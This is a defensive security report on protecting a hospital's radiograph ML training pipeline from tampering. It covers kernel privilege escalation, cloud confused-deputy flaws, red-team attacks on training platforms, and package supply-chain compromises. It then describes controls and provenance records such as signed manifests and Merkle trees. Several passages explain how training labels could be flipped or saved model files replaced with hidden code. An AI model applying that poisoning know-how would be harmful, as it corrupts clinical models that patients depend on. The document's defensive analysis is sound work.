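CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 1 May 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). At that point, Microsoft was mainly seeing people test the published exploit. On 5 May, NHS England (2026) reported active exploitation and considered further exploitation "highly likely".

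Shared research servers are particularly exposed because many people run their own code on them. The HTCondor project, which makes software for distributing computing jobs, warned that anyone allowed to run a job could exploit the flaw. EGI's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026), a notice to research computing centres across Europe, gave them until 13 May to patch their systems, apply a workaround or shut down the affected services. EGI rated the flaw above its standard severity score of 7.8 because, on shared systems, the damage can spread beyond the component that contains it.

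In the radiograph network, data scientists might run their notebooks (documents that combine code and results) on the same server as the converter. Separate accounts would normally keep an intruder who had compromised a notebook from reaching the converter's files, but on an unpatched server the intruder could become root and take the key the converter uses to write to storage. If the server held no such key, root access there wouldn't be enough to change a training set stored elsewhere.

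Patching the kernel usually requires restarting the machine. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) records that an emergency restart killed every running job on the university's cluster. According to Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026), Norway's national research computing service restricted logins while it patched and had its main clusters running again that evening. A hospital may be tempted to delay patching until a long training run finishes.

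The Hacker News (2026) lists kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 as fixed. Distributions can add the fix to an older kernel without visibly changing its version, so a hospital should check its distribution's notice.

UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) has nine entries through July and marks two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as exploited. TechRadar's *Linux users beware* (2026) reports that CISA listed three more exploited Linux flaws in September, including one that lets a local attacker gain extra privileges.

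Attackers also use old flaws. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned in June that attackers were escaping from containers through a flaw that Linux developers had fixed in 2022. Servers with graphics processors have additional software to patch. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit for these servers that might allow privilege escalation and data tampering, but it doesn't mention any attacks.

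A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is usually a stronger barrier than a container. But EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker in a virtual machine take over its host. UW–Madison lists no exploitation of Januscape.

In late May 2026, somebody gained access to parts of Lengau, a shared South African supercomputer used for bioinformatics among other work, and installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*, reports that the government blamed unspecified vulnerabilities in the ageing system. Mzekandaba doesn't mention altered research data.

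### ConfusedComposer

Google Cloud Composer is a managed version of Airflow, in which Google runs the orchestrator and the customer supplies the pipelines. *ConfusedComposer*, by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw that let someone who could edit a Composer environment gain much broader rights.

Composer lets such an editor add Python packages to the environment. To install them, it used another Google service, Cloud Build, which ran under its own default service account. An installation script in a malicious package would therefore have run with Cloud Build's rights. It could have sent the attacker the service account's access token, a temporary credential.

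That account had access to Cloud Storage, where a hospital might keep its training set, and to the registries that hold packages and container images. Tenable concluded that full ownership of the customer's cloud project was "well within reach". The attacker needed only permission to update the Composer environment, not direct access to Cloud Build.

According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Composer*, the company reported the flaw on 19 October 2024, and Google had fixed it for new environments by 30 January 2025. Google scheduled the fix for existing environments for April 2025. Composer now installs packages under the environment's own service account. Tenable rated the risk as medium and doesn't mention any attacks that used the flaw.

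### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. The deputy is a program that acts on requests from others, and it is "confused" when it uses its own rights to do something the requester couldn't do directly. A records clerk with keys to every filing cabinet would be a confused deputy if the clerk gave visitors without keys any file they asked for.

In ConfusedComposer, Cloud Build was the deputy. It received the request from Composer, a legitimate Google service, but the package came from a user with fewer rights than Cloud Build. Tenable had found a similar flaw, ConfusedFunction, in another Google service. Tenable argues that such flaws are likely wherever cloud providers build one service on top of another, because customers may not know which accounts act on their behalf.

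Attackers have exploited the same pattern in other AI software. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. Anyone with a login could run another user's workflow with that user's credentials, because Langflow didn't check who owned the workflow. From 25 June 2026, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use the flaw to look for cloud credentials, database secrets and keys to language models. A label extractor built in Langflow might well hold all three kinds of credential.

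In *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, Arghire (2026) reports another case, from August. MLflow is a program for tracking training runs and storing models. Attackers were making MLflow servers send requests to internal systems and using the responses to steal credentials.

The way Google installed Composer's software also had a weakness. According to Tenable's *CloudImposer*, Google included a package from its private repository in Composer, but the installation command also searched PyPI and gave it priority. An attacker could therefore have published a malicious package on PyPI under the same name, and Composer would have installed it even if the command specified an exact version. PyPI blocked Tenable's test package within seconds, but it had already run on Google's internal servers. Tenable thought an attacker could have reached millions of servers, including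 customers' servers. Google believed the package would have failed its integration tests before reaching customers, and it found no evidence of exploitation. Google has since fixed the flaw.

### IBM's attacks on training platforms

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on the machine learning platforms MLflow, Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML. Hawkins works for IBM X-Force Red, a team that has carried out these attacks in authorized tests of clients' security. The attacks all rely on valid credentials, which attackers might find in shared folders or public code, or obtain by phishing.

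| Platform | What the attacker had | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | A token that could change the team's code repository | Control of the computer that runs the training code |
| SageMaker | Full access to SageMaker | Root access to a notebook's computer |
| SageMaker | Read-only access to SageMaker and Amazon's S3 storage | Copying finished models |
| SageMaker | Read-only access to SageMaker, full access to S3 | Replacing saved model files |
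| Azure ML | A data scientist's access token | Replacing saved model files |
| MLflow | A password left in a notebook | Copying finished models |

Hawkins calls the replacement of model files "model poisoning", but the attacks hide code in a saved file, as with the malicious MONAI checkpoints, and do not alter training data. The computers in the first two rows may still contain training data, and they often hold passwords for other systems, such as an organisation's main data store. Full S3 access is not limited to models, so an attacker with those credentials could presumably also overwrite the hospital's radiographs and label table if they were kept in the same Amazon account.

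The attack through the code repository required no SageMaker permissions, because the training environment fetched the altered code and ran it with the environment's own permissions. A hospital data pipeline that automatically fetches its label-extraction script would have the same weakness.

Hawkins recommends that teams protect people who work on model training as carefully as they protect database administrators, with multi-factor authentication and, if possible, separate accounts for training systems. Access tokens should expire, and notebooks shouldn't contain passwords or run as root. Teams should also shut down idle computers, restrict and log access to the storage behind their models, and check model files for tampering.

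The advice is sensible, but its storage measures are for models, so a hospital would have to extend them to images and labels. Apart from expiry dates for tokens, the recommendations do little to protect the code repository.

### Counting who can change the training set

The access list for a storage system shows which accounts can write to it, but not who can control those accounts. A hospital can find out who controls them by working backwards from the training set. The table below is an invented example for the radiograph network, with a managed Airflow service as the orchestrator. In the table, an identity is a person or a service account.

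| Identity | Can write to the training set directly | Other identities it can act through |
|---|---|---|
| Converter | Yes | None |
| Label extractor | Yes | None |
| Split script | Yes | None |
| Storage administrator | Yes | None |
| Orchestrator | No | Converter, label extractor and split script, because it starts them and chooses their code |
| Build service | No | Converter, label extractor and split script, because it builds the software they run |
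| Data engineer | No | Converter, label extractor and split script, by editing their code |
| Platform engineer | No | Orchestrator, by adding a package to its environment |
| Data scientist | No | Build service, by adding a package to the shared list |
| De-identification program | No | None |
| Training job | No | None |
| Integration engine | No | None |
| Archive copying job | No | None |

Four of the 13 identities can write to the training set directly. The analyst then looks for identities that can act through one of those four, and finds the orchestrator, the build service and the data engineer. Repeating the search for these three adds the platform engineer, who can act through the orchestrator, and the data scientist, who can act through the build service. No other identity on the list can act through either of those two, so the search ends with nine identities that can write to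 the training set directly or through others.

Let *W*₀ be the set of identities that can write directly. *W*ₙ₊₁ contains every identity in *W*ₙ plus any that can act through a member of *W*ₙ. The sets here have 4, 7, 9 and 9 members, and the analyst can stop once a set is the same as the one before.

The hard part is finding the links. For each identity already in the set, the analyst should find out who can:

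- change its code, settings or installed packages
- start it with different instructions
- read its passwords or keys
- reset its password or give themselves its role

Some links come from software flaws and don't appear in any permission settings. Apache's *CVE-2026-59245* describes a naming clash in an Airflow component. A user with access to a pipeline named "DAGs" silently gained access to all pipelines, including the right to edit them. *「Apache Airflow」の分散処理機能に脆弱性* (2026), from the Japanese news site Security NEXT, reports another flaw, which Airflow's developers fixed in version 3.4.0 in November. In some configurations, an account that could write to Airflow's message queue might be able to run code on the machines that run the pipeline's steps. Neither source mentions attacks.

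Shared machines can add links too. If the de-identification program and the training job ran on the same unpatched server as the converter, an intruder in either one could use Copy Fail to take the converter's key. The count would then rise from nine to eleven, and patching the kernel would bring it back to nine.

Google's fix for ConfusedComposer, however, wouldn't reduce the count. Before the fix, the platform engineer could have acted through the build service. After it, a package the engineer adds runs with the orchestrator's rights, and the orchestrator controls three programs that write to the training set. The fix still limits what else an attacker could reach in the cloud project.

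The count of nine identities that can reach the training set matters more than the count of four on the storage access list, because an attacker can start from any of the nine. If every identity were equally likely to be the foothold, the chance that it led to the training set would be 69%, whereas counting only those on the access list would give 31%. In practice, some footholds are much more likely than others. Data scientists aren't on the access list, but they install many packages, so they are more exposed to credential-stealing malware than a storage administrator who rarely installs anything.

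Attackers can also start close to the training set. Arghire's *Critical Orkes Conductor Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (2026) reports that in September attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them run code on the Orkes Conductor orchestrator without logging in. In the radiograph network, an intruder who controlled the orchestrator would be one step from the training set.

The count doesn't include anyone who can only change the pipeline's input, such as an intruder who rewrites reports in the integration engine. Restricting write access to the training set won't stop such changes.

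## Limiting what a compromised component can change

Nine identities in the radiograph network can write to the training set, either directly or through another account. Preventive controls can reduce that number or limit what each identity can alter. Protecting the original records first makes sense because a hospital with clean originals can rebuild everything else. The team can then secure the accounts, the programs that open files and the software supply chain.

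### Originals and accounts

Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. If the research archive used this setting, an intruder who controlled the copying job could add false scans but couldn't overwrite real ones. OpenSSF's August 2025 guide similarly advises that a pipeline should never delete or replace its original data.

The main drawback is the extra storage needed, because every correction is saved as another copy. Vanderbilt's copying job, which merges late files into an archived session, would have to save a new version each time. If the converter always reads the newest version, an intruder can upload a false one without changing the original. Some storage services also let an administrator lift the lock. The lock also protects data that was altered before it arrived, such as a report rewritten by a compromised integration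 engine.

Next, each pipeline step needs its own service account, with access only to its own input and output. The converter would read scans and write images, while the label extractor would read reports and write the label table. An intruder in the converter could then corrupt images but could not change the label table. After the converter and the split script lose write access to that table, seven of the nine identities can still write to it.

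Separate accounts cost little money, but somebody has to maintain their permissions. When a step fails because it lacks a permission, the quickest repair is to grant it broad rights, and few people remember to remove them later. The separation also fails if two steps keep their keys on the same unpatched server, where an intruder can use a flaw such as Copy Fail to take both sets of keys.

### File parsers and formats

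The programs that decode images need the most isolation, because they open files that outsiders may have crafted. A team can run the decoder in a small virtual machine with no network access and no credentials for the archive. Another program passes one study into the virtual machine and collects the pixels. An attacker who takes over the decoder with a malicious file then can't steal archive credentials or send data over the network.

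Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an intrusion that shows why the credentials matter. An attacker took over firewalls through a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. In one US network, the attacker decrypted a service account's password, which was stored on the firewall management server, and then tried passwords on every user account.

Even an isolated decoder, if hijacked, can return false pixels for the study it has open and, if it keeps running, for every later study. Starting a fresh copy for each study limits the damage to one patient but slows the pipeline. A container would start faster but is a weaker barrier. A DICOM server has to accept connections, so the team can't cut it off from the network completely, but a firewall can restrict it to known scanners and archives.

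Unsafe deserialization has a simpler remedy. The team can store images, tables and model weights in formats that hold only data, such as PNG, CSV and safetensors, and refuse to load pickle files. This blocks the kind of attack that the two MONAI flaws allowed. Old files have to be converted, which the team should do once on an isolated machine. Some libraries silently fall back to pickle when they can't read a file, so the team has to disable that too. Data-only formats still need parsers, which may have memory flaws, and they don't prevent false labels.

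### Packages, builds and outbound traffic

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the pipeline's package list gives a hash for every dependency, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Version labels are weaker because attackers can redirect them, as they did with 76 of trivy-action's labels. That attack could not have reached a project that specified the component by its hash. But hashes only guarantee that the file is the one somebody chose, so a team that updates its list during an attack will record the malware's hash.

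An internal mirror, a private copy of approved packages, gives the hospital one place to make that choice. In SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'*, Mike McGuire of the security company Black Duck recommends installing from such a mirror instead of public repositories. Somebody has to run the mirror and answer requests for new packages. A mirror that automatically fetches anything a user asks for adds little protection, and one that keeps a malicious package after PyPI has withdrawn it can spread the malware for longer. The installer must also use only the mirror, because searching PyPI as well creates the risk seen in Google's Composer.

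Teams should install packages on a build machine that holds no patient data or storage keys, then copy the finished software to the pipeline. Malware that runs during installation then has little to steal. The attack on the security scanner Trivy exposed LiteLLM's publishing token because the scanner ran where that token was available. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of Endor Labs argues that the attackers chose security tools because such tools run near valuable credentials. Data scientists will dislike being unable to install packages on the machines that hold their data. A separate build also doesn't stop malware that runs on import, because that malware is copied to the pipeline with the finished software.

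Allowing the pipeline's machines to connect only to listed addresses, such as the storage service and the language model that reads the reports, can help stop malware from sending out stolen credentials or downloading more code. The October LiteLLM malware sent stolen credentials to its own web domain, which such a list would have blocked. Its second component checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of further code, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). A list that included GitHub would have allowed the check but blocked the download from an unlisted address. The list needs upkeep, and it doesn't stop an attacker from sending data out through an allowed cloud service or altering labels in memory, which requires no network connection.

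### Two-person approval and an inventory

Under two-person approval, the pipeline runs a change to its code, prompts, settings or package lists only after a second person accepts it. In the radiograph network, the data engineer, the data scientist and the platform engineer could no longer reach the label table alone. Four identities still could: the label extractor, the storage administrator, the orchestrator and the build service.

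Approval slows the work, and the reviewer has to understand the change being approved. A one-line change to the treatment of "possible pneumonia" looks harmless to somebody who doesn't know how many reports contain the phrase.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows how approval can fail. The attacker had tokens from three engineers. Help Net Security reports that the attacker used one account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete the workflow records. According to IT-Administrator, one token belonged to a project owner, and the attacker used it to switch off the rule that protected the code from unreviewed changes. The project had tied publishing to an account on one office laptop, but that week it had temporarily widened the release rights so that two engineers could ship daily fixes.

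A hospital can make approvals harder to forge by requiring a physical security key for each one, since a thief can't copy the key from a log file. Nobody who edits the pipeline should be able to switch off this rule on their own.

An inventory of software components does not block attacks, but it shortens the search for affected systems when a flaw becomes public. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that PHP also runs inside firewalls, phone systems and vendor products where people may not expect it. The hospital can generate inventories for its own code but needs the vendor's help for everything else. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to give the regulator an inventory. Inventories go out of date quickly, and they can mislead when a repaired program keeps its old version number.

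### What the OpenSSF guide adds

For data engineering, OpenSSF also recommends encrypting sensitive data, protecting stored files against alteration, logging access, keeping versions and testing backups. It advises giving each data source a trust level and its own access controls, so that a cleaning job can't mix carefully checked records with doubtful ones. This suits hospitals that combine several sources, though OpenSSF concedes that it is difficult with large and varied datasets.

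The guide names several free tools for this stage:

| Tool | Use | Limit in the radiograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Great Expectations, Deequ | Check data against rules | A false "no finding" is still a valid value |
| DVC | Keeps versions of datasets | A version can record a poisoned table faithfully |
| YData Profiling | Shows missing values and outliers | 250 changed labels in a million hardly move a total |
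| ARX | Anonymises data | Protects privacy, not labels |
| Scorecard, Allstar | Assess projects' security practices; enforce code review | Cover code, not patient records |
| CycloneDX, Dependency-Check | List components; find known flaws | Cannot find flaws that nobody has reported |

The limits in the last column are inferred from what the tools do, but OpenSSF acknowledges similar gaps. It says that data engineers often lack built-in ways to check a dataset's integrity or detect tampering, and that general security tools don't adequately address where training data comes from. Code scanners also don't account for machine learning, so they might flag a dangerous file permission but would probably miss an altered labelling rule. The guide is therefore a good checklist for the software around the data, but its data tools mostly catch accidental errors.

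### Updating now or waiting

A dependency cooldown, in which a team waits some days before installing a new release, gives other people time to find any malware in it. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, Xinference, Lightning and agent-framework in 2026 all lasted less than a day. GMO Flatt Security, which holds back new PyPI packages for three days, told customers that the October LiteLLM release had harmed none of the company's users. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with how briefly the malicious releases lasted.

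A delay before installing updates is easy to set up. Willison (2026) lists support in the Python installers uv and pip, and pip has accepted a relative delay such as "seven days" since April. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted a delay, most commonly seven days. One further project had mistyped the setting's name, so its updates arrived immediately even though its file appeared to contain a delay. Willison notes that GitHub made a delay the default in July.

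*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that a delay also postpones security fixes, which teams often can't wait for, and doubts that the delays prevent much. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that the method works only because somebody else installs the malware first. This was partly true in March, when a crashing computer revealed the LiteLLM malware. In October, however, several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Scanners can therefore do much of the detection that critics attribute to victims, though an attacker could still write malware that stays dormant for ten days.

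The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows the opposite danger, that waiting seven days to install an update can leave a server open to attack. Researchers at the security company Calif had used an AI model to find two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server. Details leaked before the planned release, and the PHP project rushed out a fix on 21 October. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by that night. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on a decoy server on 17 October, four days before the fix.

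Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The flaws were harder to exploit on real systems than in a demonstration, but nobody knew that on 21 October, and some break-ins may still be unknown.

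The malicious LiteLLM release came out on the same day as the PHP fix. The release was removed from PyPI at 13:23 UTC and the PHP fix arrived at about 14:00, but LiteLLM's infected Docker images stayed up until 14:20. A team that responded to the PHP alert by immediately rebuilding everything from the latest images could have fixed the PHP vulnerability and installed a credential stealer.

Hurried updates can also break systems. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, directly links only one of them to hurried patching. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to patching after the PHP alert, although the agency itself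 described routine maintenance. The other organisations gave different causes, such as a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun deploying in the summer. The outages are therefore weak evidence that fast patching is generally harmful.

The workload is a firmer concern. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the wider increase in published flaws to AI. Attackers also use language models to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs, so publishing a fix can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A team that treated every security fix as an emergency would have little of its waiting period left and no time for testing.

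### A decision rule

A reasonable rule is to wait seven days before installing an update, and to shorten the wait only when an attacker can reach the flaw it fixes.

| Update | Example | When to install |
|---|---|---|
| New features or ordinary repairs | A routine LiteLLM release | After seven days |
| Security fix for code that outside files and messages can't reach | pydicom's index flaw, if the converter never opens an index | After seven days |
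| Security fix for reachable code, with no public exploit | Orthanc's overflows, on an archive that accepts outside scans | Within three days, after a test |
| Security fix for reachable code, with a public exploit or known attacks | PHP2Shell; the MONAI Label flaw | The same day, or disconnect the program until it is safe |

An attacker who compromises a parser without network access or credentials can do much less, so the team can more safely take the full three days the rule allows to test the parser's update.

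An urgent exception to the installation delay should cover only one version of one package. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) demonstrates a one-week delay with a time-limited exception for a single package. Before installing the package, the team can compare it with its public source code. This would have revealed three extra files in the October LiteLLM release, but it wouldn't have caught the Xinference compromise, where the malicious change was in the code itself.

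For a short test, the team can run a few hundred stored images through the old and new converters and compare the results, which may reveal a broken update or tampering. Unlike most hospital systems, a training pipeline can stop for a day without affecting patients. The integration engine usually can't, because it also carries messages for clinical care.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, a package system for Java, and found that some flaws became public weeks or months before the fixed release. Until a fix exists, no update rule helps, and the hospital depends on isolation. When the fix did come first, most projects still did not install it before the flaw became public, and most of the delay passed before anyone had proposed the update. A planned seven-day wait does less harm than leaving an update unscheduled.

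### Proofs for parsers

Machine-checked proofs may become a way to avoid some parser flaws. Such a proof establishes that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Few libraries have one because these proofs have usually taken experts years to write. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could make them practical for an imaging library.

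The most useful property to prove about a DICOM parser would be that it never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. The overflowing multiplication made this false for Orthanc's image reader, so an attempt to prove it would have failed and would probably have revealed the bug.

A proof covers only the property that someone specified. pydicom's path traversal flaw did not violate memory safety, so ruling it out would take a separate proof that the program never accesses files outside its folder. A proof may also assume that the program runs one task at a time and that its input stays below a set size, but an image server may handle many connections at once and very large scans. The compiler and the operating system can introduce errors too, and any change to the library requires a new check.

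Even a perfect parser would convert a falsified radiograph, and it wouldn't stop a malicious package elsewhere in the pipeline or an attacker with a stolen password. The hospital should find out whether anyone has proved any properties of its DICOM library, and should keep the parser isolated either way.

### Old systems, vendor software and small teams

Hospitals often can't install updates. At the time of the PHP emergency, 73% of PHP installations online were running versions without active support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). ITPro reports that older versions got no official fix, but Lowenstein Sandler specifies that the project published limited source code repairs for versions 7.4 to 8.1, and that organisations may need their vendor to supply a usable package.

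An old image archive that nobody can patch should accept connections only from the machines that need it. A newer server can copy the archive's scans into write-once storage, so that the pipeline reads the copies and never the archive itself. This protects scans once they are copied, but an intruder could still alter them in the archive before then.

The hospital may be unable to change accounts, replace a parser or inspect the code in vendor-controlled software. It can still restrict the product's network access and give it an account that can't write to the training set. Before buying, the hospital can ask for a component list, a deadline for security fixes and permission to isolate the product. These terms are much harder to get after the contract is signed.

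Small research teams lack people more than equipment. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security work among eight roles, from solution architect to dedicated security engineer. A group of three can't fill them, but it can switch on write-once storage, give the label extractor its own account and pin its packages without hiring anyone. The hospital's IT department could run one package mirror and one isolated image decoder for all research groups to share.

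Approval is harder to arrange when only one person understands the code. The team could require it only for changes to the labelling rules, the split script and the package list, and ask someone from another group to review them. That reviewer wouldn't need to follow every line if each proposed change came with a count of the labels it altered.

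## Recording provenance so that changes show

Preventive controls reduce the number of people and programs that can alter a training set, but never to zero. In the radiograph network, four identities could still rewrite the label table after the hospital introduced two-person approval. The hospital can at least make later changes visible by recording provenance (where each data item came from and which steps changed it) in a form that an intruder can't edit without detection.

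### Hashes, manifests and signatures

Cryptographic hashes, the file fingerprints used to pin software packages, can also protect data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte value for any file, from a one-line report to a CT scan. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that make these functions secure: it is difficult to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an input that produces it. An intruder who alters a radiograph therefore can't adjust the rest of the file to make it match the old hash.

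A manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash, one file per line. One script hashes the files to build the manifest, and another checks the dataset later by hashing the files again and comparing the results with the list. An altered file no longer matches its listed hash, a deleted file leaves a line without a file, and an added file has no line. The hashes for a million images take up 32 MB.

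An intruder who can write to the storage could change an image and then update its line in the manifest to match. A digital signature on the manifest makes this detectable. Software computes the signature from the manifest's hash and a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact manifest.

The private key has to stay off the machines that the manifest protects, for example in a separate signing service. That service must also check what it signs, because it becomes another confused deputy if it signs anything a pipeline account sends.

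An intruder could also restore an older dataset along with its older manifest, whose signature is still valid. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, shows which manifest is current. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, keeps such a log. It also ties short-lived keys to people's existing identities, which makes signing easier, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

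### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets someone check one image against a single signed value, without the full manifest. Suppose a dataset has four images with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The hospital hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, and *c* and *d* together to get *f*. It then hashes *e* and *f* together to get the root, which it signs.

To check the third image, a data scientist needs the image, the hashes *d* and *e*, and the signed root. Hashing the image gives *c*, combining *c* with *d* gives *f*, and combining *e* with *f* should give the root. The hashes *d* and *e* are called sibling hashes because each sits beside a value on the path from the image to the root.

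Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. Since 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a tree over 1,000,000 images needs 20 levels above the image hashes. A data scientist can check one image with 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes. If the hospital legitimately replaces an image, it only needs to recalculate that image's hash and the 20 above it.

A successful check shows that the image belongs to the signed dataset, but not that the other images are still there. To find out whether someone has dropped records, the team has to rebuild the whole tree and compare the roots.

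### Tying labels to images

Dahme, who found that relabelling 48 truck recordings was enough to hide most trucks from a sound classifier, also proposes a defence. Each pipeline step signs its output before the next step uses it. Once the recordings have become picture-like files, the pipeline builds a Merkle tree in which the hash for each sample is

SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of recording ‖ hash of picture),

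where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The training program recalculates the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match.

Because each hash covers the label as well as the files, flipping one label changes the root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes each item's source, its licence and a hash describing its preprocessing. A hospital could add the patient's research number and whether the image is for training or testing, so that moving a patient between the two sets would also change the root. The code should put clear separators between the fields, because otherwise identifier 12 with label 3 gives the hash the same input as identifier 1 with label 23.

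Dahme signs the manifests with ML-DSA-65, a scheme that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. Dahme argues that an attacker could save signed manifests today and forge new ones once a quantum computer can break older schemes. The precaution is reasonable for records that have to last decades, but saving the manifests wouldn't help the attacker, who would need only the public key to forge new ones. A root that the hospital had already entered in an independent log would also expose a later forgery.

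Dahme reports only one test of this defence, in which a poisoned manifest made the program stop. Dahme doesn't measure the time or storage needed, or test the defence against an attacker who controls a signing step. The claim that the design removes the trust that both attacks exploit is too strong. Dahme lists the code that generates the pictures among the places an attacker might control, and the pipeline builds the tree after that code has run. If that code were malicious, its output would still get valid hashes and a valid signature.

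Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes each item as it enters the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and adds up the hashes. The total is the same in any order, which suits shuffled training data. In their tests with batches of 32, checking took 13% of the data pipeline's running time for a set of 50,000 small images and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% for conventional checking on an ordinary processor. The stored hashes and source labels added 5 to 6.5% to the size of the datasets, but the images were only 32 pixels square, so the share would be tiny for radiographs.

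Sentry can compute the total only after every item has passed through. If the total doesn't match, the model has already trained on the altered data for one epoch, and the team has to discard that model.

### A signed record for each step

A signed manifest shows whether the data have changed since someone signed it, but not how they were made. To record how they were made, each pipeline step can issue a signed statement. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain, defines a format for these statements with three parts: a subject (usually the output and its hash), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). SLSA, an OpenSSF framework, uses this format to record how software was built. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), an SLSA record includes the builder, the parameters and the dependencies.

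The subject of the label extractor's statement would be the label table. The predicate would list the hashes of the reports, the labelling script and any prompt, along with the package versions and the service account. Before using the table, the split script would check that the table's hash matched the one in a statement signed with the label extractor's key. If someone with a stolen storage key changed 250 labels between the two steps, the hashes would no longer match.

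*VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for medical imaging datasets. For labels that experts draw by hand, the standard has machine-checked fields for who made each label, when, and with what tool.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs built a chain of signed records called *Atlas* (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of attacks of the same name). Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reviewer can trace a model back to its data. The steps run in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a measurement of the code it loaded. This should make tampering harder even for an intruder with root access to the server. But a malicious package that the program imports would also run inside the protected area.

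In preliminary tests on two text models, *Atlas* added less than 8% overhead to training. Spoczynski and colleagues give no separate figure for data preparation, and they argue for the system's security without testing it against real attacks.

Someone also has to check these records properly. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) tried nine manipulations on a program that decides whether a model is ready for release. In one, a team presented a fairness result from an older dataset, and in another, a team signed its own test result. A version of the program that mainly checked for valid signatures stopped three. A stricter version, which also checked who had signed, when, and for which data and rules, stopped eight. Checking took about 42 microseconds per record, so a million records should take less than a minute.

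The manipulation that got through changed a file that nobody had listed as an input. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public projects that use DVC, the dataset versioning tool, and found that about two thirds had at least one step that relied on undeclared code. These were ordinary mistakes, but an intruder could exploit them. If the label extractor's record omitted a helper file with the rule for "possible pneumonia", somebody could change the rule while every listed input still matched. A tool that automatically lists all imported code would close most of this gap. In the DVC projects, it reduced the share of code updates after which a pipeline reused an outdated result from 3.3% to 0.4%.

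### Signing close to the source

A serious limit of all these records is that a signature made after the compromise certifies the poisoned data. The malicious LiteLLM release in October, for example, had a valid signature. Similarly, if an intruder in the integration engine rewrote a report before the hospital first hashed it, every later check would pass. The hospital should therefore sign each image as close to the scanner as possible, and each report in the radiologist's reporting system.

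The DICOM image standard already allows the device that creates an image to sign it, so that anyone can check later whether the pixels have changed (DICOM, 2024). It also allows a technician or physician to request another signature when approving an image (DICOM, 2026).

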